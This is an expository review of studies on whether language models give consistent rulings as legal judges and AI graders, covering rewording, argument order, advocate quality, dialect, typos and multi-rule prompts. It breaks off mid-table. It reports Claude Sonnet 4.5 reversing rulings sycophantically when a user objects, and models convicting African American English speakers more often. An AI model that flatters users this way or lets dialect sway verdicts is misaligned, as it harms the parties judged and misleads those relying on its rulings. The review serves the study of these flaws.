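Kieffaber et al. (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, accept Choi's criticism of language models and propose using a classifier, which assigns its input to one of a fixed set of categories instead of composing text. They report that their classifier, Arbitrus, answered consistently across all the variants in a small version of Choi's test. They also argue that consistency, so long as it can be amended, is the highest aim of a judge in any legal system.

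The authors built Arbitrus, so they have a stake in the result. The test also checks only whether rulings stay the same, so they would still need to show that Arbitrus changes its ruling when the material facts change.

Being a classifier probably doesn't make a system steady, either. Purushothama and colleagues in effect used their language models as classifiers, comparing only the probabilities of two outcomes, and the rulings still flipped. A classifier also computes its result from the words it receives, so a rewording can shift its scores. Training a system on many wordings of the same case might reduce that shift, but the improvement would come from the training, and one could train a language model the same way.

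### Results from newer models

Few experiments on legal cases reword only the question and use models from 2026. Several recent tests change something else. The criminal-law study by Chen and colleagues, for example, tested GPT-5.2 mostly by altering the case file.

The closest follow-up to the nine-form test used GPT-5, a 2025 model. Dawson Petersen, working with two members of the original team, gathered new human answers to similar insurance disputes and tried fewer forms of the question. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 was relatively robust to the changes when it reasoned before answering, but still differed from the human consensus. This supports the suspicion that forcing an immediate answer caused much of the inconsistency in the older models. A relatively robust model may still change some of its answers, and an operator with thousands of claims would want to know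 how often.

In a footnote, Arbel and Hoffman report how consistent more recent models were in a test of whether models could work out the contents of a hidden clause from the rest of a contract. For 145 recently filed contracts, they described a dispute and asked the models whether party A should win, then asked in a separate session whether party B should. The answers were consistent about 85% of the time. In the remaining cases, the answers implied that both parties should win or that neither should.

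That is no better than the lowest possible figure for adding "not" in the older study, where the rate was between 15% and 33%. The comparison isn't fair, though, because Arbel and Hoffman had removed the clause that would have settled the dispute, which must have left many of the cases close, and because the 15% includes any run-to-run variation. Still, the result suggests that the problem persists in the newer generation of models.

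Changing an AI grader's instructions can also change its accuracy. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested current models as graders with a basic instruction and with shorter and longer ones. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy stayed between 96.8% and 97.6% throughout, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 99.6% with the basic instruction to 82.3% with the long one. Two models with similar accuracy under one instruction can therefore differ widely under another. A longer instruction may ask for something slightly different, though, so the comparison doesn't test wording alone.

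In their main experiment, Arbel and Hoffman ran six models from 2026 twenty times each, shuffling the order of the answers. The models usually agreed, and they identified the meaning of the hidden clause 88% of the time. One contract was for supplying bottles, and its hidden clause set the price of surplus stock that the supplier had made because of the buyer's forecast. The models correctly identified the clause's subject in 84 runs. In 81 of those runs, they gave the same wrong answer to a follow-up question about what the supplier could charge, choosing the price fixed elsewhere in the contract.

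## Does the way a case is written up change who wins?

The parties to a dispute write most of the case file, and some write better than others or can pay a better writer. Suttle and Lillis measured how much this matters by using language models as advocates as well as judges.

### Swapping the advocates

Suttle and Lillis used 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The American ones came from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the arguments. The researchers wanted advocates of unequal ability, and early tests had suggested that these four models differed. Each model wrote 150 arguments for each side, of up to 300 words each, for a total of 1,200 across the four models.

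Twenty judge set-ups then ruled on the cases. Most of the set-ups came in pairs that ran the same model with more and with less reasoning. In every trial, the judge read one argument for each party, each written by a different advocate. The advocates were assigned to parties at random, so each would win about half the time if the judge ignored the quality of the advocacy. Any departure from half is a sign that the advocate made a difference.

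For two advocates, the measure of persuadability is:

persuadability = |m1 - m2| / 2n

Here m1 and m2 are the numbers of trials that each advocate won, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other wins 25, the difference is 50, and dividing by 200 gives 0.25. The score is 0 when the advocates win equally often and 0.5 when one of them always wins. At 0.25, a party wins on average 75% of the time with the better advocate and 25% with the worse one, so swapping the advocates changes its chances by 50 percentage points, twice the score.

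Across all pairings of the four advocates, the judges' average scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, meaning the better advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won between 63% of trials and just over 90%, the highest figure coming from DeepSeek's chat model as judge. The large commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) ruled for the strongest advocate in 66% to 79% of these trials.

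The lowest scores in the range overstate the effect. The formula ignores which advocate is ahead, so chance alone raises the score. With about 100 trials per pairing, a judge that decided by coin toss would average about 0.04. All twenty judges still departed from an even split by more than chance would explain.

### Better points or better prose?

An advocate can gain an advantage by raising better points or by presenting the case better, but only the advantage from presentation is immaterial. Suttle and Lillis tried several ways to separate the two.

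For half of the arguments, the advocates saw only the facts and the central legal question. For the other half, they also saw a summary of the arguments from the real case, which presumably included the best points. If the judges were responding to the points, giving every advocate the same summary should narrow the gap between them. The average score fell in 14 of the 20 judge set-ups, but the differences were generally small and none was statistically significant.

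They then had two copies of the same model argue against each other, but showed the real arguments to only one. The informed GPT-4o beat the uninformed one in 56% to 68% of trials, depending on which of four judges ruled. For GPT-5.1 the range was 51% to 59%. The informed copy won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, but only one result was significant by itself, and the pairings shared cases, so the results are not independent. GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, gained more, as one would expect if the real arguments included points it would otherwise have missed.

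A comparison between countries also suggests that content matters. Language models have learned more American law than Irish law, so they should be better at recognising a good legal argument in an American case. In 34 of 40 comparisons, the judge was more persuadable on the American cases than on the Irish ones. But there were only five cases from each country, so the difference may come from the particular disputes.

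These results show that legal content affects how persuasive an advocate is, but they don't show how much style matters. Most of the gap between advocates remained when all of them had the same list of points, but advocates with the same list can still differ in substance. One may choose stronger points, connect them to the facts more carefully, or answer the objection that matters. Isolating the effect of phrasing would require keeping the points fixed and rewriting only the prose, which Suttle and Lillis did not do.

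Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and said which was more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest. The AI judges may therefore be marking GPT-4o down for something in its writing that would not bother a lawyer. But the graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, when guessing would have produced agreement on about 90, so their ratings are a poor standard of quality.

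The number of separate points in an argument affected some judges. The advocate with more points won 55% to 59% of the time when the four Qwen set-ups judged, but only 43% to 45% of the time when Gemini 3 Pro did. A lawyer who knew which model would decide the case could add or cut points to suit it. An extra point may be a good reason to rule for that side, but its merit doesn't depend on which model reads it. The counts are rough. Suttle and Lillis had Claude Sonnet 4.5 count the points, and when two research assistants counted them in 50 arguments, their counts matched for only one argument.

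All of these figures come from appeals that had divided real judges, so the cases were probably close. Advocacy might affect the outcome of almost no routine claims, even if it decides many split appeals.

### Reversing the order of the arguments

Changing the order of the arguments is a cleaner test of immaterial change than varying their quality, because no legal rule favours the party named first. Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. The winner changed in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% to 17% with GPT-5.1, and 16% to 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest rate was 58%, with GPT-5-nano at its minimal reasoning setting.

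A steady preference for one position explains only part of the effect of listing order. Eight of the twenty judges had a statistically significant preference, three for the party listed first and five for the party listed second. The other twelve also changed their rulings when the order changed, but in both directions, so an operator can't correct for that by giving one position a fixed handicap.

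Some of these rulings would have changed on a second run anyway. To measure this, Suttle and Lillis had each judge decide the cases repeatedly without any arguments and recorded how often it gave its usual answer. They conclude that, for almost all the judges, reversing the order had a substantially greater effect than this background variation. That conclusion is too strong for some of the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its larger reasoning budget, gave its usual answer in 92% of runs. Two runs could therefore disagree up to 15% of the time, because either one could depart from the usual answer. Since 11% of its rulings changed when the order was reversed, run-to-run variation could account for all of those changes.

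Claude Sonnet 4.5 is different. With its larger reasoning budget and no arguments included, it gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs should disagree in at most 6% of trials, but reversing the order changed its ruling in 18%. The order evidently affected its rulings, unless adding the arguments made them much less stable.

### When a low score is a bad sign

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average persuadability of the twenty judges, at 0.08 to 0.09. A judge could score this low because it forms its own view of the case and keeps to it. It could also score this low because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one, so it chooses more or less at random and every advocate wins about half the time. The reversal test suggests the second explanation, since a judge choosing at random would change the winner in about 50% of trials.

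To distinguish the two explanations, Suttle and Lillis removed one of the advocates. Each judge first decided a case without arguments, then decided it again after reading only GPT-5.1's argument for the side it had ruled against. A judge with a firm view should usually keep its ruling. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed its ruling 82% of the time, and two small Mistral models, which had also looked hard to persuade, changed theirs 75% and 86% of the time. The large commercial models changed theirs only 7% to 19% of the time. Persuadability scores can therefore mislead an operator choosing a judge, since the judge with the lowest score was one of the least independent.

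The study's most direct evidence that presentation affects rulings comes from another version of this test. The same advocate made the same kind of argument, but it appeared as a user's reply to the judge's own earlier ruling. With its larger reasoning budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its ruling 55% of the time, up from 11% when the argument was part of the file. GPT-5.1 became slightly less likely to change its ruling. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training a model to be helpful. The problem largely disappears when both sides' arguments are presented together, because there is then no single user's opinion to agree with.

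### Dialect in a defendant's statement

Writing style can also reveal something about the writer. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether dialect alone would affect a verdict. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. For example, one writer says "I be so happy" about waking from a bad dream, and the translation is "I am so happy". They also used tweets in each dialect that were not translations of each other.

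The researchers presented each tweet as the defendant's statement and gave the models no other evidence. They compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted", after adjusting for how likely each word was without a statement. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In a second experiment, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose between a life sentence and a death sentence. They chose death 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

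The tests covered twelve versions of five models, the newest of which was the 2023 version of GPT-4. The larger models associated the dialect more strongly with negative stereotypes than the smaller ones. Training on human feedback had made GPT-3.5's explicit descriptions of Black people more favourable, but it had no clear effect on how the model responded to the dialect.

The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, so there was no evidence to weigh against the dialect. The 6.6-point gap shows the direction in which dialect affected verdicts, but it's a poor guide to how many verdicts would change in a trial with witnesses and forensic evidence.

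Later tests cover newer models, but they mostly ask for ratings of a person or a text instead of verdicts. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared how 19 models treated standard English and African American English. Eighteen rated speakers of African American English as more toxic, and 14 rated their texts as less credible. The credibility ratings matter most for rulings, since many disputes depend on whom the judge believes. Most of the gaps were modest, but Llama 4 Maverick put the probability of imprisonment at 0.000 for speakers of standard English and 0.220 for speakers of African American English.

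The bias can also grow when a model sees both dialects at once. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence, rudeness and articulacy. When the models rated each tweet separately, the differences between dialects were mostly small to moderate. When they rated the two versions together, the differences grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. A case file with statements from both parties resembles the side-by-side test, so testing one statement at a time could underestimate the bias.

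The effect isn't confined to English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that models linked German dialects with being uneducated, and the link was strongest in GPT-5 Mini, a fairly recent model. These studies haven't tested whether any of this would change a current model's ruling on a full case file. It would most likely do so in a close case that depends on one person's word against another's.

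### Typing errors and tone in messages to a doctor

Medical triage gives better evidence on surface errors, because researchers could change the writing without changing the medical facts. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took 61 cancer cases with messages from patients and 147 health questions from Reddit. They altered each text in nine ways and gave the results to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a specialised medical model. From each reply they extracted three yes-or-no recommendations: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether the case called for further clinical resources.

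The researchers subtracted the changes that appeared when they resubmitted the original texts. For advice about managing the problem at home, the extra changes were:

| Alteration | What it did to the text | Extra changes in advice |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | Added exclamations and words such as "really" | 12.9 points |
| Hesitant tone | Added words such as "maybe" and "I think" | 9.8 points |
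| Typing errors | Inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions | 7.0 points |
| Exclamation marks | Replaced the full stops | 6.8 points |
| Stray spaces | Inserted spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions | 6.4 points |
| Lower case | Removed all capitals | 6.0 points |
| Upper case | Put everything in capitals | 5.4 points |

The other two alterations swapped or removed the patient's gender in cases where it was medically irrelevant. They produced extra changes of 7.8 and 7.4 points. The other two recommendations changed less, by about 3 points on average.

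The changes in advice also tended towards less care. On average, altering the text switched the advice from seeking help to managing at home about 4.6 percentage points more often than resubmitting the original text did. In cases where clinicians had supplied the right answer, the rate of wrongly telling patients to stay at home rose by about 4 percentage points.

Some of these alterations might reasonably change a doctor's response. "I think I've developed a rash" is a less certain report than "I've developed a rash", and a dramatic tone could indicate how much pain a patient is in. Capitals and stray spaces give no such information. The 5 to 7 points for the purely typographical changes are therefore the better estimate of how much irrelevant wording affected these models, since some of the larger effect of tone may have been legitimate.

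A small Llama model rewrote the messages for tone and also extracted the recommendations from the replies. Gourabathina and colleagues checked its work by hand, and any extraction mistakes should have affected the resubmitted originals too. The greater limitation is that all four models have since been superseded, and their replacements may handle misspelt words better. The experiment's design is still useful because it measures the background variation and uses errors that real patients make.

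### Descriptions of the defendant

A party can also add details about a person that have no bearing on the legal question. In *JUDICIOUS*, Dai and Lin (2025) tested the effect of such details in Chinese criminal cases. They collected 55 real cases covering 11 charges, such as theft, fraud and intentional injury, and had AI models write another 495 similar ones. They then added descriptions of the defendant's age, gender, sexual orientation, wealth or appearance, which produced 7,150 altered cases. One defendant's home had been destroyed by a flood, another took extravagant holidays abroad, and another had large, bright eyes. They kept ages between 18 and 75 because Chinese law tends to treat defendants outside that range more leniently.

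Six small models, with 6 to 13 billion parameters, had to name the charge. In all but one of the combinations of model and trait, the share of correct charges changed by no more than 4 points. When the added text called the defendant pretty, the share fell by 57 points for Lawyer-LLaMA, a model trained for legal work, and its leniency score rose almost to the maximum. Dai and Lin's score counts a failure to name any valid charge as lenient, so the model may have stopped answering the question rather than treated attractive defendants more leniently.

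Small overall shifts, like those in the other models, can hide many changed answers. The Chinese version of Llama 2 got about as many charges right with the descriptions as without them. Dai and Lin also compared its answers case by case, sorting them by whether the charge was the same as the correct one, more serious, lighter or something else. Agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.16 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Many answers had changed, but the changes had largely cancelled out. Run-to-run variation could account for part of that.

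According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026), JudiFair, a larger Chinese collection, contains 177,100 case files derived from 1,100 judicial documents and measures inconsistency by how often the decision changes when a single irrelevant label does. This measure avoids the cancelling. The labels listed in *LLMs on Trial* (2025) describe officials, with details such as the prosecutor's wealth and the judge's gender, as well as the parties.

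The margins should also usually be large when the task is to name the charge, because a defendant's appearance has no bearing on whether an act was theft. Sentencing leaves a judge far more discretion, so a description of the defendant could matter more there. Dai and Lin also planned to test prison terms, but most of the six models predicted them too poorly for the comparison to be useful.

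## How steady are AI systems that grade other AI systems?

Most of the data on irrelevant wording come from AI graders. A grader reads an instruction and one or two pieces of text, then returns a label from a short list, such as "yes" or "no", or "A" or "B". Researchers can count how often the label changes without interpreting a written opinion, and they can use large collections of items that people have already labelled. Legal tests have had much less material to draw on, such as the 15 appeals that Suttle and Lillis used.

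Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Justice or Prejudice?* that developers use AI graders' verdicts to score models on benchmarks and as the reward that other models learn from. Random flips do limited harm to a benchmark score, because flips in opposite directions mostly cancel. A consistent preference for some style of writing doesn't cancel, and a model that learns from such a grader can pick up the style. Developers usually check a grader by comparing its verdicts with human ones across a whole collection, but a grader can pass that check and still change its verdict on individual items when the instruction changes.

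### Two wordings of one instruction

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 models as graders on 880 items. The graders decided whether 250 statements were true, rated 250 summaries for coherence from 1 to 5, chose the more relevant of two passages 250 times, and chose the better of two chatbot answers 130 times. Each item came with two versions of the instruction. One instruction for the first task was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Another was "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

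The researchers also submitted each version twice, at temperature zero for every model except Claude Opus 4.7, and subtracted the changes that appeared between identical runs. The extra changes that came with the rewording, in percentage points, were:

| Grader | True or false | Rating from 1 to 5 | Better passage | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.7 | 18.1 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.6 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
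| Kimi K3 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0 | 18.0 | 3.6 | not completed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.8 | 22.0 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| An older Gemini Flash | 10.0 | 29.8 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.2 | 33.0 | 7.0 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.4 | 33.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 |

The averages leave out results where a grader gave inconsistent judgments on more than 10% of identical texts. Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses. After Bellibatlu and colleagues accounted for this, only the first two averages were clearly above 2 points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful in practice.

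The ratings stand out mainly because a five-point scale allows more ways to disagree. Most changes were by a single point. When the researchers counted only moves between a high rating (4 or 5) and a low one (1 to 3), the average fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. The ratings were also hard to get right. The best grader matched the experts' rounded average 45% of the time, and a grader that always answered 4 would have matched it 35% of the time. Many summaries were probably borderline between two ratings.

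Bellibatlu and colleagues report that size did not predict steadiness among three Qwen 3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their conclusion concerns only the changes beyond run-to-run variation, so it may not contradict the earlier evidence that larger models are steadier. The total rate of changes, which includes run-to-run variation, fell with size on all four tasks. It went from 14.8% to 11.2% to 4.8% on the true-or-false task, and from 23.1% to 13.1% to 4.6% on the choice between chatbot answers. The largest model was the steadiest overall, mostly because it varied less on identical text. Some of the smallest model's changes were answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

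Nobody independently checked that the two instructions in each of the forty pairs mean the same thing. The pair about factual correctness seems close enough, but if the instructions in another pair differ slightly in meaning, any change in ruling caused by that difference would be counted as unsteadiness.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), a smaller test, found a higher rate. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each chose between two answers to each of ten questions, twenty times under each of two instructions. The majority verdict changed between instructions in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question. With so few combinations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, and the estimate is even less certain because both models judged the same ten questions.

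Chance may account for some of those five changes. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and ran the models at a temperature of 1. Even when the instruction stayed the same, 13.6% of verdicts on the full set of 29 questions differed from the model's majority verdict. If a grader picks one answer 55% of the time and the other 45%, two sets of twenty identical trials will produce opposite majorities in about 30% of cases. One of the instructions also told the model to work step by step, which is more than a change of wording.

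### Asking the opposite question

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 models a question and its negation, and let them reason before answering. In one case the prohibited goal was a phishing email. The grader answered "yes" both when asked whether a chatbot's response provided concrete guidance towards that goal and when asked whether it avoided doing so. For the first question, it reasoned that the response would trick users into changing their credentials. For the second, it reasoned that the response suggested changing passwords, which is not a method of capturing them. As with the split appeals, each reason looks tolerable until the two are compared.

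The models judged 1,000 answers for truth, 300 responses for dangerous guidance, 1,000 comments for toxicity and 1,000 sentences for grammar. The average share of contradictory verdicts across the four tasks was:

| Grader | Contradictory verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3% |

A grader that tossed a coin for every answer would contradict itself half the time. The smallest Llama contradicted itself on 92% of the grammar items, so it nearly always gave the same answer whichever question it received. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity items but only 4% of the grammar items. Such a wide gap suggests it misread one particular question, since a general weakness with negation should have shown up in the grammar task too.

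The stronger models handled negation much better than those in the nine-form insurance test. They were newer and could reason before answering, but many of the items were probably easier too. Hwang and colleagues did not subtract run-to-run variation, so the effect of the wording alone may be smaller than 5.7%, even for the best model. Their questions about dangerous guidance are not perfect opposites in ordinary English, because "avoid" can suggest a deliberate effort.

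### Changing the look of the answer

The style of the answer being graded can also affect the grader's verdict. For *Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, researchers used actual disagreements between graders and people to identify features that graders seemed to reward and people didn't. They then modified the answers in cases where the two had agreed and measured how often the grader's choice changed.

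EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) gives the preprint's average reversal rates for five features:

| Feature of the answer | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The mean across all five features is 16%. The article's summary gives it as 28.6%, which is the figure for lists alone. GPT-4o was more sensitive to lists than the average grader, and it also reversed 36.6% of its verdicts in a separate test that changed the length of the answers.

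Some of these changes may affect an answer's substance. Recasting an answer as a comprehensive list may add points, and focusing on implementation may make it more useful, so a grader could have a good reason to change its verdict. Adopting a professional tone is the change most likely to be purely stylistic, and it still reversed about one verdict in seven.

Labels attached to an answer can have a similar effect. *The Silent Judge* had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of explanations and pairs of creative texts marked with invented origins or dates. Both models preferred texts marked "New, 2025" to texts marked "Old, 1950", and favored those marked "Expert" most. The 1950 label could be a reason to distrust an explanation, which may well be out of date, but it is hard to see how it makes a story worse.

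*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that misleading cues changed the verdicts of newer graders that can investigate before they rule, for example by checking files. These graders included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. When the strongest graders' verdicts changed for the worse, it was usually because they gave the cue too much weight when assessing what they had found. They had rarely cut their search short or invented evidence, so a longer investigation would not necessarily have helped.

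### One rule or fifty-seven

A grader's verdict can also change when it is given more rules to check, even if the original rule and the answer keep the same wording. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, a Princeton study by Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), describes a parent who asks a chatbot whether a 10-year-old can safely take melatonin to sleep. The chatbot replies that it is generally safe, suggests trying it for a few weeks and doesn't tell the parent to see a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a breach when it checked this reply against only the rule that forbids regulated advice. It found no breach when it checked the reply against 57 rules from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, including that one.

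When graders were inconsistent, they were almost always more lenient on a rule that was part of a longer list. The inconsistency grew with the number of rules in every model tested.

This is a change of context. The rule and the reply keep their exact wording, but the grader is given 56 other rules and must make 57 decisions instead of one. A test that only swapped synonyms within the rule would not reveal the problem, and rewriting the rule until such swaps no longer changed the ruling might not fix it.

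A reply that breaks one rule breaks the whole set, so the two verdicts contradict each other unless another rule creates an exception. Reading a rule alongside the others could sometimes justify a different interpretation, just as lawyers read a clause in the light of the whole document. But the published extract from Haiku's reasoning mentions no exception. It includes "a minor concern about missing a safety disclaimer" but no major problem. In another case, a chatbot urged someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to drive instead of a drunker friend. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B classified this as encouraging illegal behaviour when given one rule, and as encouraging safe behaviour when given all 57.

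Grading many items together may also make a grader less steady. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent coherence items to Claude Haiku 4.5 directly, it changed 0.2% of its ratings between identical runs. When they ran it inside an agent harness (software that manages the model's work) and gave it fifty items at a time, it changed 31.6%. The harness also hid the temperature setting, so the batches may not be the cause. Either way, a grader's steadiness in a direct test is weak evidence of its steadiness inside a larger system.

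### Steady accuracy, changed answers

The best evidence that rewording does little harm comes from *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026). Graders read thirty-step logs of an AI agent playing a text game and had to name the one step where the benchmark's creators had planted an error. In 285 logs, Xu and Gao had another model paraphrase the agent's reasoning at the faulty step. They reviewed 60 of the paraphrases by hand and found 56 equivalent to the original and four only slightly different.

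GPT-4.1 found the error in 174 of the original logs and 178 of the paraphrased ones. Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 167 of the original logs and 168 of the paraphrased ones. Neither change is distinguishable from zero, and either set of logs would have given nearly the same overall score.

Accuracy is a poor measure of flips, though, because gains and losses can cancel out, as they did for one model in Dai and Lin's criminal cases. It also ignores a switch from one wrong answer to another. Xu and Gao report enough counts to separate these:

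| Effect of the paraphrase | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same step named | 241 | 239 |
| Right answer became wrong | 12 | 10 |
| Wrong answer became right | 16 | 11 |
| Wrong answer became a different wrong answer | 16 | 25 |

GPT-4.1 changed 15% of its answers and Claude changed 16%, while their accuracy changed by 1.4 and 0.4 points respectively. Three of Claude's answers to the paraphrased logs were counted as wrong because they were in the wrong format.

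The paraphrase may not have caused these changes. When Xu and Gao paraphrased the step before the error instead, GPT-4.1 changed 37 answers, down from 44, and Claude changed 46, the same as before. The counts also include any run-to-run variation, and an answer can change more easily when there are thirty steps to choose from than when there are two parties. The test does show that these graders didn't depend on the exact phrasing of the error to find it.

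Xu and Gao added one uninformative sentence to the steps after the error, where the agent's reasoning had been blank: "The trajectory continues with the information available at this step." OpenAI's o3 then named a different step as the error in 88 of 311 logs. Of those changes, 33 were from wrong to right, 19 from right to wrong, and 36 from one wrong step to another. Its accuracy rose by 4.5 points, which on its own would look like a mild benefit and would not show how many answers had changed.

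Steadiness under rewording also doesn't predict how a grader will respond to other harmless edits. Xu and Gao trained four small Qwen graders on the benchmark's own labels, and all four found the planted error in nearly every log. When the researchers paraphrased the faulty step for two of the graders, neither lost accuracy. But in the original logs, the agent's reasoning always stopped at the error. When Xu and Gao filled the blank steps after it with plausible reasoning, the four graders lost between 31 and 99 points of accuracy, because they had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped.

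### Do newer graders flip less?

In comparisons within a model family, newer models are mostly steadier. Hwang and colleagues found that GPT-5 had a lower contradiction rate than GPT-4o on toxicity (2.1% against 5.5%) and truth (5.6% against 8.5%). On dangerous guidance, both models had rates of about 10%, with GPT-5's slightly higher.

In *JudgeSense*, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the steadiest of the 16 graders with usable results on all four tasks, while an older Gemini Flash was among the least steady. The gap is slightly smaller when differences between identical runs are included, because the newer model varied more between those runs. Even so, it changed 16% of its coherence ratings, compared with 31% for the older model. The Llama models did not show similar progress. Llama 4 Scout was the least steady of the 16, and Llama 4 Maverick did worse than the older Llama 3.3 70B on two tasks, better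 on one and about the same on the other.

Some recent models seem steady under rewording only because their ratings already vary between identical runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 26% of its coherence ratings when the same instruction was repeated, and rewording the instruction raised that by only 2 percentage points. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not count such results as steadiness. They also draw no conclusion about how model generations compare, because newer models differ from older ones in size and training as well as age. They tested no OpenAI models as graders and dropped three flagship models because of the cost.

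### How far the results carry over to disputes between people

A grader and an AI judge can be the same model, computing a label from text in the same way, so the weakness very likely remains when the text is an insurance claim instead of a chatbot's answer. The rates are much less likely to carry over, because they depend on how evenly balanced the cases are and on what the developer trained the model to handle carefully.

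*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) found that models were much easier to sway in some fields than in others. The researchers tested 11 models on decisions in ten fields, changing details such as a person's credentials or the framing of a proposal. In finance, changing the credentials flipped 23% of decisions and changing the framing flipped 20%. In criminal justice, education and customer service, almost nothing flipped. The researchers suggest that developers have given those fields special attention in training. It's also possible that the criminal cases were clearer, or that an analyst's credentials are a fair reason to trust an investment tip. Since rates can differ this much between fields, a rate measured on chatbot answers could be far too high or far too low for a particular kind of dispute.

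The findings about the form of the ruling probably apply better to other systems. A system that rates something on a scale, such as the urgency of a patient's symptoms from 1 to 5, resembles the coherence task, so its rulings would probably change more often than two-way rulings, mostly by one step. A system that checks an insurance claim against a long policy resembles the task with 57 rules. If it were lenient in the same way, it would miss exclusions that it would apply if it read them one at a time, which would favour the policyholder.

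Average scores are less informative in disputes than in grading. GPT-4.1's 28 changes between right and wrong moved its benchmark score by only 1.4 points because most of them cancelled out. In a court or a claims department, the 12 changes from right to wrong would mean that 12 people lost because of a paraphrase or chance, and the 16 corrections in other cases would not help them.

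## Do irrelevant facts that sway people sway a machine given the same case?

Case files often contain facts that a judge should ignore, such as how likeable a defendant is. In some experiments such facts have changed human judges' rulings, and researchers have since given language models the same files. When the file set out the relevant law, how likeable the parties were had little effect on the models' rulings. Changing the instruction or the order of the evidence had a larger effect.

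### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, adapted a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and gave it to 31 US federal judges. The trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding and abetting war crimes by supporting the troops who committed them. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his support towards the crimes. Each judge worked alone and had up to an hour to affirm or reverse the conviction.

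The researchers varied two features of the file. In one version the officer was Ante Horvat, who deeply regretted the violence and had become vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. In the other he was Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The file also contained one of two earlier appeal decisions. One held that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported affirming, and the other that it was necessary, which supported reversing. Neither precedent was binding, but both were legally relevant. The officer's attitude after the war was legally irrelevant unless a judge took remorse as evidence of his state of mind during it, and no judge gave that as a reason.

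The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they affirmed the two convictions differed by 45 percentage points. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character. The same researchers, Spamann and Klöhn (2024), also gave the case to 91 law students and report in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* that the students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

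Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. They ran each of the four versions 25 times at a temperature of 0.7. The differences they report between the groups imply these rates of affirming the conviction:

| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Affirming | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
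| Reversing | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
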